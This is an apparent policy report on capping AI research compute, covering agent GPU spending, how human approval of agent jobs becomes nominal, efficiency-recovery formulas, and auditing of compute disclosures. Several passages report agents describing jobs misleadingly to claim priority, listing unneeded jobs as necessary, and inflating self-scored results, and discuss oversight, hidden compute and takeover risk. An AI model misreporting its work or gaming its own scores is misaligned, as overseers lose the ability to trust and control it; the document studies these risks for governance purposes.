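| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which kept all 32 GPUs available continuously, but doubts that a cheaper set-up would change the horizons dramatically. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents mostly adjusted settings, and the contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept.

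A research manager could use such a figure as a ceiling on what an agent may spend before a person takes over. The ceiling would need frequent updating. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the newest models could change the results, and neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra was among the six. METR measured agents working alone, and a person helped by an agent may do better than either would alone.

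### How approval becomes nominal

Whether a person can meaningfully approve each job depends first on how many there are. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one agent that submitted about 150 jobs to a shared cluster over ten weeks, or about two a day, which a supervisor could easily review. The four Athanor agents submitted 500 jobs in 104 hours, or about 115 a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost ten hours a day.

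If only one in a hundred of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents submitted jobs at the Athanor rate, reviewers would face about 8,700 requests a day, enough to occupy 90 people full-time. That workload makes it tempting to let a model approve requests instead. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced SchedMate, reports that its advisory model handled about 480 jobs an hour on one GPU.

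The load is also growing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. Reviewers also slow research down. Early versions of Athanor required a form for each training recipe, an approval for each experiment and a central scheduler. Zhou and colleagues dropped all three because they found that these controls constrained stronger agents more than they helped. A company racing its competitors will probably reach the same conclusion.

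Even if there were enough reviewers, they would know less about each experiment than the agent that proposed it. A request for 50 optimiser runs, with five repeats of each, looks like careful science, and only someone who had worked through the decision rule would see that most of the runs were unnecessary. Agents can also describe a job misleadingly. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) warns that if a cluster gives special priority to trial runs, an agent could claim that priority for production work.

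Even when every agent is honest, a manager who gives chips to whichever one reports the best result can end up rewarding luck. In one version of AIRA2, agents scored their own solutions instead of having a separate program do it. After 72 hours, that version scored 56.3 on the human leaderboards, compared with 76.0 for the full system, and it had not improved since the first day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to noise, such as lucky splits of the data and bugs that inflated scores.

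Over time, managers may simply follow the agent's ranking. This would often be sensible, since 82% is a good record and the managers may do no better. But the experiments at the bottom of the list never run, so nobody finds out which of them the agent misjudged. A laboratory could check by giving a small share of its chips to proposals picked at random from those the agent rejected. If these did nearly as well as the top-ranked ones, the ranking would add little.

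Using a second model as the approver may not help much if it is a copy of the first. The four Athanor agents were copies of the same model. All four built on the same public dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives afterwards, so a fifth copy acting as approver would probably have approved that choice.

People can also lose track of what the compute has produced. The Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People supplied the compute and set the budgets and general directions, then had to review the studies separately to decide which deserved attention. Anyone renewing those budgets would have had to finish that review first or rely on the agents' own accounts of their work.

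### The case for delegating anyway

A hard budget is still useful. RSIGym stops at $500 however persuasive the agent is, and the limit holds even if nobody understands the experiments. For controlling the total amount of research, a spending limit that software enforces is probably better than thousands of approvals that nobody has time to think about.

Agents may also waste less compute than people do. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a production GPU cluster, in which the average successful job came within 0.1% of its best training result with 62% of its GPU time still to run. In the Athanor campaign, jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and for less than 1% of those hours was a GPU idle because an agent hadn't yet decided what to do. A job can hold a GPU without using it well, as the optimiser example shows, but this is also true of jobs that people run.

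The largest time savings in *ComputeWise* came from giving agents less control over scheduling. Pakhomov and colleagues had the agent write a plan before anything ran, listing each job, why it was needed to answer the research question, and which early results would make it unnecessary. A program then started and stopped the jobs and called an agent only when a result needed judging. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the extra time. Pakhomov and colleagues wanted to save GPU time, but a human reviewer could also use such a plan, reading one document per research question instead of 50 job requests.

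Plans would still need a sceptical reader, because an agent can list unnecessary jobs as necessary, and some agents did. A hard budget limits how much compute agents use, but people still have to decide what the research is for and whether to renew the funding. They also have to revisit the size of the budget, since 40 GPU-hours will produce more research as methods improve.

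## How efficiency gains loosen a fixed compute budget

If a laboratory halves the number of chips it uses for research, the remaining chips will eventually do as much as all of them did before, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. How long this takes depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

### Getting more from the same chips

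The simplest way to save compute is to write faster code, which does the same calculation in less chip time. Modal's agent in the Parameter Golf contest did this by moving a slow compression step from a CPU to a GPU. The gains are smaller where people have already searched hard for them. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster at a cost of $3,300.

Researchers can also stop unpromising runs early. In the *ComputeWise* test, agents often failed to do this on their own, but a program that followed an agent's written plan removed most of the waste.

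A larger saving comes from proxy experiments, which are small runs that stand in for large ones. Suppose a team wants to compare ten mixes of training data for a model that takes a million GPU-hours to train. At a thousandth of full scale, the ten tests use 10,000 GPU-hours in total, or 1% of one final run, instead of the 10 million they would use at full scale. The small runs are useful only if the best mix in them is also the best in the large one. A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave training on human feedback as an example where this might fail. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on the small models might have dropped it.

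To reduce this risk, researchers train a series of models of increasing size and fit a scaling law, usually of the form

L = E + k × C^(−α)

In the scaling law L = E + kC^(−α), L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are fitted constants. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an α of 0.093 for a modern model design, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss. If a new method lowers k without changing α, small runs are a good guide to its value. If it changes α, its value at full scale could be much larger or smaller than small runs suggest.

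Agents have some skill at predicting experimental results, but Bansal and colleagues tested this only on small competitions and did not test extrapolation to larger models.

Better training methods, including new model designs and better data, produce more capability from the same amount of compute. The Athanor agents more than quadrupled a small model's average score, although they only matched the version the model's developer had already released.

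None of these results shows how much more research a whole laboratory gets from each chip. In interviews with Forethought in 2024, researchers considered a scenario with 900 times as much cognitive labour and compute growing as usual. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. They expected the largest savings in small experiments, where coding time is most of the cost. Teams already remove most bugs before a large run, so agents can save less there.

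### How long until the old budget returns

A laboratory's effective research budget is roughly s × N × A, where s is the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, N is its number of chips and A is algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a cap lowers the share from s0 to s1 while N stays fixed, and A grows by a factor g each year. After t years the budget is s1 × N × A × g^t. It equals the old budget, s0 × N × A, when g^t = s0/s1. Taking natural logarithms gives the recovery time:

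t = ln(s0/s1) / ln(g)

In an illustrative case based on Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the share of compute used for AI research falls from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the gains offset this cut after ln(4.4)/ln(3), or about 1.35 years. If g = 6, they offset it after about 0.83 years.

If the cap is a share of total compute, adding chips has the same effect, because the amount allowed under the cap grows with the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, 15% of the new total exceeds 66% of the original total after ln(4.4)/ln(4), or 1.07 years, even if algorithms don't improve. When chips and efficiency both grow, their yearly factors multiply, so fourfold chip growth and g = 3 give twelvefold growth per year.

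| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (g) | Recovery time with chips fixed | Recovery time with chips quadrupling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | Never | 1.07 years |
| 2 | 2.14 years | 0.71 years |
| 3 | 1.35 years | 0.60 years |
| 6 | 0.83 years | 0.47 years |
| 10 | 0.64 years | 0.40 years |

### What the laboratory still loses

A 15% cap still holds the laboratory back after its effective budget recovers, which the table shows happening within about a year. The laboratory would have had the same efficiency gains and new chips without the cap, so its uncapped budget would have been 4.4 times as large at any date. With steady growth, the capped laboratory reaches each level of effective budget later than it otherwise would, by a delay equal to the recovery time that the formula gives. This delay lasts as long as the cap does.

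Giving up more than three-quarters of its research chips sets OpenAI back only about 13 months in chip numbers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability needs multiplicatively more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests.

The delay will be longer if the cap also slows the efficiency gains, which is likely because finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments and agents. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which raises compute to the power of 0.45, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would reduce the pace of research to 51% of its previous level. If agents do nearly all the work, research effort would fall in proportion to the chips, to 23%. The next table applies both figures to a laboratory with g = 3 and a fixed number of chips.

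| Pace of efficiency gains under the cap | Efficiency growth a year | Old budget returns after | Uncapped budget as a multiple of the capped one after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0 times | 1.35 years | 4.4 |
| 51% | 1.8 times | 2.6 years | 13 |
| 23% | 1.3 times | 5.9 years | 24 |

The longer times are probably overestimates, because they assume that research stays at the slower pace, when it should speed up again as each chip does more. The slowdown would also be milder if agents duplicate one another's work. A laboratory can also learn from other companies' discoveries, which its own cap does not slow.

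Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. With chips quadrupling and g = 3, the formula alone gives a delay of about seven months, but a year is plausible if the cap also slows efficiency gains. They say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

### The dispute over g

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the starting point for many estimates of algorithmic efficiency. It found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so g was about 2.8. Forethought quotes a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. With that range, the recovery time in the 66%-to-15% example could be from 11 months to two and a half years.

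Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay whose author has worked on several such estimates, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate includes post-training (the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text), which most earlier estimates largely left out. Published estimates for pre-training alone range from about 1.1 to 300. The companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over many years. Parker Whitfill, co-author of the elasticity study, has argued that one estimate could be too high by a factor of up to nine, because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date.

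Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 avoids some of these problems. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a g between 2 and 5 from this difference. This is only one example, though, and developers can tune a model to do well on a benchmark without improving it as much at other work.

Part of the disagreement is about what g measures. Matching an existing model takes less compute than building a better one, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, but the original had to be trained first. A capped laboratory can use distillation to reproduce its existing capabilities with less compute, but it needs other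 improvements to go beyond them. A high g measured from how quickly developers match existing models would therefore make a cap look weaker at the frontier than it is.

Estimates of g also mostly concern the cost of training a model, while a research compute budget is used for experiments and agents. The cost of running a language model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, according to an informal analysis that Forethought cites. This is a tenfold fall each year, partly due to cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The cost of running agents may therefore fall faster than the cost of experiments, especially if experiments have to grow with the largest models.

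The value of g can also change. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled its pace, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If algorithms had been improving threefold a year and now improve twice as fast, g rises from 3 to 9 and the recovery time with fixed chips falls from 16 months to 8. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. In that case, g will fall unless research effort keeps growing, and a cap would limit research effort.

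### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these estimates come from years when training compute was growing fast. If a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, a laboratory with capped compute gets its full benefit. If the method saves more in larger runs, some of the measured progress in algorithms came from having more chips, and a laboratory with a fixed supply would not get that part of the gain.

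Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without innovations from the period that Ho and colleagues studied. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. The combined changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

They then compared the older LSTM design, at several sizes, with the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models. To reach a low level of performance, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a higher level, it needed 1/29, and the advantage kept growing with scale. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level the trend for notable models had reached in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

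| Source of efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Factor at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that grow with compute account for 88% of the total gain. The total is well below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found, and it implies a g of 2.1 instead of 2.8. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

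Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to compare growing compute with fixed compute. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew at its historical rate, but only about every 13 months when compute stayed at 10^18 operations. Recovering from a 4.4-fold cut takes 2.14 doublings, or about 15 months at the first rate and 28 months at the second. Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the Transformer, and a laboratory can't count on another invention of that size during a cap.

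This evidence has large gaps. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and they extended their curves across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. They ran no experiments on training data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

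Some of the evidence missing from Gundlach and colleagues' analysis would strengthen the case that efficiency gains depend on scale. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought cites two later studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with compute. The gain from data filtering may instead shrink with compute, since another study found that filtering helps small training runs but stops helping when compute is plentiful. Nobody has published a clear measurement for reinforcement learning.

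Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains depend on scale but expects the correction to be small. Comparing today's models with LSTMs inflates the Transformer's measured gain, because compute has grown for years since the Transformer was introduced. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods, so only a year of growth can distort the result. In a hypothetical example, a company's new model uses 3 × 10^25 operations and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. At the previous year's scale, the new methods reduce the compute needed by only 2.5-fold.

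With those two values of g, the recovery time for the 4.4-fold cut is 1.23 or 1.62 years, a difference of less than five months. The companies could replace the invented numbers with real ones by training a scaled-down model with their newest methods, and Davidson urges them to publish the results.

### Finding new methods under a cap

A cap could also change which methods a laboratory discovers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm may look only modestly useful, or even harmful, in a small run and still be the best choice in a large one. A laboratory limited to proxy experiments would reject such an algorithm.

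*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. If that continues while a company's chips quadruple each year, the ratio of its chips to the needs of its most compute-intensive experiments would still grow under a share cap, but only by a factor of two a year. The company would take 2.1 years to regain the ratio it had before the cap.

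Josephson counts DeepSeek's most effective innovations among the methods that work best at scale, which suggests that a company short of chips can still find such methods. The commenter who disputed Josephson's conclusions thought that small experiments with careful scaling analysis might have been enough to find the modern versions of major advances. If agents get better at such analysis, a cap on experiments will slow discovery less.

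Managers would also choose which work loses compute. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. After a 4.4-fold cut, a company with the same spending pattern could keep its final runs at full size by giving them 42% of what remained. It would keep the gains from every large-scale method it already knew, but compute for experiments and agents would fall by about 85%. A cap on total research compute therefore doesn't have to make the next model smaller, though it may leave the company with fewer new ideas for the model after that.

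### Share caps and fixed caps

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, it matters more whether a cap is a share of compute or a fixed quantity. Under a share cap, the permitted training runs grow with the company's chips, so the gains that come with scale return and become easier to find. Forethought remarks that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times.

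A fixed limit on the size of training runs would keep those gains out of reach for longer. Forethought therefore thinks such limits would work better than earlier estimates implied, including one in a treaty proposal that assumed the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Lifting the limit could then cause a sudden jump, because the company would get larger runs and the methods that suit them at the same time.

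Regulators could also tighten a share cap every year. With g = 3 and a fixed number of chips, they would have to lower the share from 15% to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two to keep the effective research budget at its level just after the cut. If the number of chips also quadrupled in the first year, the share would have to fall to 1.25% by the end of that year. Setting these numbers in advance would require a reliable value of g, so AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjusting the shares to match. It also warns that a constant share provides most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable.

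## How a cap on research compute would work and be audited

A company that accepts a share cap has to report how much of its compute goes to capabilities research, and outsiders need a reason to believe the figure. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which a company regularly publishes how it has used its compute and an independent auditor checks the figures. The company then moves compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research.

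The reporting would be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on it. Otherwise, a company could obey a rule on the chips auditors can see and break it on the rest. Even a deployment lag, which isn't a rule about compute, depends on the reporting for this reason. Lifland prefers a cap on all AI R&D compute to a rule that only delays training runs. During a delay, researchers keep finding better methods, which rivals could steal or the company could apply all at once when training resumes.

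### Logging every job

The company first builds a database that records the GPU-hours, chip type and time for every job, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account key, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
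| Internal inference | Account key, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the data feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work being monitored |

Transcripts are missing for work under a zero-data-retention agreement, which bars the company from keeping the text. The log then contains only token counts.

Records that link each job to its code, its data, the agent that launched it, and the instructions a researcher gave that agent would contain far more than a scheduler records. An auditor could trace a job back to those instructions, or start from an agent and find every experiment it launched. These links are valuable when four agents can submit 115 jobs a day, as in the Athanor campaign. The logging software should probably create them automatically, because if agents fill them in, the auditor is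 relying on the agents' accounts of their own work.

### Turning the log into percentages

The company next converts all its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as the work an Nvidia H100 chip does in an hour. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s, and uses 30,000 of the newer chips for capabilities research. By chip count, capabilities research takes 15% of the total. After conversion, it takes 75,000 of 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 21%. A ratio of 2 instead of 2.5 would give 20%. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

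AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities compute as compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. A coding agent's tokens would count as capabilities compute while it works on a training experiment, but not while it fixes payroll software.

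Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Counting idle chips in the total lowers research's measured share. If a company devotes 20% of its compute to capabilities research and then receives enough chips to raise its total by a quarter, the share falls to 16% before the new chips do any work. A cap on the share of compute in use would avoid this.

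Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each disclosure would explain the methods, list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

### An example with invented figures

Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure with the following shares, which are not any real company's figures.

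| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, data not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, data used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They describe the 2% as part of the 19%, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. Their totals for capabilities, 66% before and 20% after, also include the customer service that feeds training. The 1% in the second column follows from that 20% total.

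The starting point is roughly realistic, since it falls between Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

The reallocation moves 46% of the company's compute. Customers get a net 32 percentage points, excluding the small part that feeds training, and safeguards and other research get seven each. The company would still be above a 15% cap and would have to move another five points.

Giving most of the compute to customers makes the cap easier for AI companies to accept, because they were short of capacity in 2026 and could probably have sold the extra compute. But a company could spend the added revenue on more chips, which would raise the amount of research allowed under a cap set as a share of total compute.

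A cap also needs a period over which to measure the share. Under a 15% annual average, a company could devote 60% of its compute to capabilities research for three months and none for the other nine, which would be enough time for a large training run. Applying the cap to each two-week disclosure period would prevent this, but it would also make ordinary research harder to plan.

The reallocation is easy to reverse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises an earlier AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. Forethought warns that this compute would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down. A company under a share cap would pose a smaller version of the same risk, because it could move chips from customers back to research within days. Raising the capped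 share from 20% to 66% would more than triple its capabilities compute.

### What the one-year estimate assumes

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, assuming it starts in January 2027, about six weeks after they published the proposal. By then a company would need to log all its work, agree on how to classify it and give an auditor access. That timeline seems very optimistic for a company with tens of thousands of agents, and a later start would leave less time for the cap to work before an explosion began.

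The estimate also requires the cap to slow the discovery of better methods, because recovery time alone accounts for only about seven months.

Some of the work outside the cap will still improve capabilities. In August, AI Futures Project modelled a stricter rule, with at least 70% of compute for customers, at least 25% for published safety research and the remaining 5% for capabilities. It assumed the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, doubling the effective capabilities share to 10%. If a fifth of the 11% for other R&D in the November example also helped capabilities, it would add about two percentage points to the 20%.

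The value of the delay depends partly on when research automation becomes dangerous. AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is clearly worthwhile at "Automated Coder", the stage at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median dates for reaching that stage range from 2027 to 2030. If the later dates are right, a cap in January 2027 would mostly add time before that stage, when AI Futures Project thinks extra time is less useful.

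Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as AI Futures Project's Plan A or Plan S, an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers from August give an idea of the remaining danger: a 75% chance of irreversible takeover if development went at full speed, and about 40% under good regulation that kept the United States ahead of China.

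### Safety research that also improves capabilities

Training a model to notice its own mistakes may make it safer, but also makes it a better research agent. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, all of this work counts as capabilities research. It would have to compete for a small allowance with projects that bring in more money, and a company might cut it first. A narrower definition would protect the work, but would also let companies move capabilities research into safety teams.

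Larsen and Dean say the exact boundary between capabilities and non-capabilities compute isn't very important as long as a company can't use the latter in ways that greatly improve capabilities. To check this, an auditor has to judge how useful each project is to the next model. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two kinds and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell them apart, since the company understands its own work much better than the regulator does.

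Its August proposal avoids most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. However, safety researchers might avoid testing their methods on the company's best models in case publication revealed how those models work, which would make the research less relevant. AI Futures Project would begin with a 5% minimum for published safety research, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would allow some redactions with an auditor's approval, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

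Another option is a hard limit on total compute for research and development, which *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends as the first of several layers of restrictions. If safety research counted toward the limit, auditors wouldn't need to separate it from capabilities research, but the two would compete for the same chips.

### Customer data and outside chips

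Compute that serves customers can also contribute to research, because a company may train on its customers' conversations or on text that another model has paraphrased from them. Larsen and Dean count the compute behind such data as capabilities compute. In their example, about a tenth of the compute that serves customers produces training data before the reallocation, and about a fiftieth does afterwards. The company would have two and a half times as much customer traffic but would have to keep nearly all of it out of training.

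AI Futures Project proposes a simpler rule, under which companies agree not to train on any customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise, a customer could use the company's models to produce training data and send the best of it back. A company could also generate data before a cap begins and train on it later. The cap would still limit the training, but it wouldn't count the compute used to generate the data before the cap began.

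The company's research could also use compute that doesn't appear in its accounts. A partner could run experiments on its own chips and share the results, or the company could do its research with a competitor's models, whose compute would appear in the competitor's accounts as serving customers. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing such research. The statement wouldn't prevent it, but it would make it harder for executives to claim later that the agreement never covered outside research. Auditors could check the statement against contracts and invoices, and cloud providers could confirm some of the details.

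### Why executives might understate the share

The public learned mainly from anonymous sources that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise of 20% of compute to the Superalignment team. Under VCAD, a company would have to report the share of its compute used for safety every two weeks, and an auditor would check the number. Executives would still have reasons to make the capabilities share look small, because falling behind competitors could hurt them far more than an embarrassing report.

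Staff could understate research compute without necessarily lying. Larsen and Dean worry that staff might gradually learn which labels keep the reported number down, especially for outside compute and for work on the border of capabilities research. They also list deliberate deception by executives and conspiracies that executives don't know about.

Larsen and Dean would use legal liability to deter false reports. At first, a company would include the disclosure in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53. Later, the disclosure would appear in financial filings, or a regulator would require it and impose serious penalties for false reports. The financial route is plausible because Anthropic has already filed for a stock market listing. Larsen and Dean expect chief executives and boards to order thorough internal checks once a false number could get them into legal trouble.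 AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough without outside auditors, though it would still prefer to have them.

Outside audits can be slow and can risk exposing company secrets. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks and ended in heavy redactions. A compute audit would be narrower, and percentages reveal less than research results do. But an auditor would need to read code and transcripts every two weeks to check how compute was classified. AI Futures Project suggests using AI models as auditors, since a company can erase a model's memory after the audit. Someone would still have to make sure that the model was competent and that the company hadn't influenced it.

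Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) raises the question of who would license and pay the auditors. Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. For a compute cap, those tools would have to include a penalty for exceeding it.

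### How much a 6% error would matter

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around it. They believe auditors could use additional measures to keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this is their own claim about a new design.

If the 6% is a proportion of the reported share, a company reporting 15% might be using 15.9%, which would hardly matter. If it is 6% of the company's total compute, the same company might be using 21%, which is more serious, particularly under a strict cap.

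| Reported capabilities share | Actual share if it is six points higher | Capabilities compute compared with the reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 21% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 times |

Under the 15% cap, the extra compute would shorten the recovery time from about seven months to five and a half. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI could have trained GPT-4.5 on that many chips in four months.

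Whether auditors could achieve 6% depends on the task. Lifland divides their job into checking that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and checking that there is no hidden compute. Random sampling helps with the visible compute. Suppose a company labels 11% of its compute as other R&D, but two of those 11 points are capabilities work. A sample of 30 projects from that 11% would almost certainly include at least one mislabelled project. But if a reader had only a one-in-ten chance of recognising such a project from its description, the chance of catching at least one in a single disclosure would be about 42%. Sampling again every two weeks would help only if the readers didn't make the same mistake each time.

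Disagreement over definitions could easily exceed the error margin. If reasonable reviewers would classify a tenth of a company's compute differently, the capabilities share can vary by ten percentage points even if nobody hides anything. A 6% error is therefore plausible only after the company and the auditor have agreed on how to classify borderline cases.

Hidden compute is harder to detect because a sample from the log can't include jobs that aren't in the log. Auditors would need a separate inventory of the company's chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future, though the engineering proposals are more tentative.

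*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The company isolates its chips so that all their network traffic passes through a device the verifier owns. The device records a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted traffic, so the company can't change its account later. Occasionally, the verifier picks an output at random and asks the company to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. A more accurate prediction leaves less room in the output for results from undeclared work.

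If the permitted computation gives each observed token a 99% probability, each token leaves about 0.0145 bits unexplained, and a billion tokens leave less than two megabytes. That is far too little to smuggle out a large model, which takes up many gigabytes, but it might be enough for the result of a hidden experiment, which could be a single score. The design also doesn't show what a permitted computation is for. An agent answering questions about a new training method might produce exactly the predicted tokens, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether the answers count as capabilities research.

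Other work is at an earlier stage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that states could add to existing hardware, but calls it a working draft and asks experts to point out errors. The research note *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* explores methods that need no special hardware, and includes a warning that it is fairly likely to contain major errors.

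Cankaya's system is for rival states, a harder case than a company under domestic law. AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. A government can compel a company to open its accounts and can prosecute executives who lie, so auditors may not need to prove everything from network traffic. That makes the 6% claim more believable domestically, but none of these engineering proposals confirms it.

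Auditors could also compare the reported shares with the models a company produces. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a company reported a sharp cut in capabilities research while its base models kept improving as fast as before, auditors would have a reason to recheck the reported shares. Better algorithms could also explain the improvement, so it wouldn't prove cheating.

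### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would wait for clearer evidence of danger before asking companies to move any compute. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first specifying the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would then offer incentives for companies that pass that point to move resources away from the riskiest research. In its full report, the institute says the freed compute and staff should go either to spreading existing AI capabilities, through inference and new applications, or to research that makes further automation safer, including work on helping society withstand AI-driven disruption.

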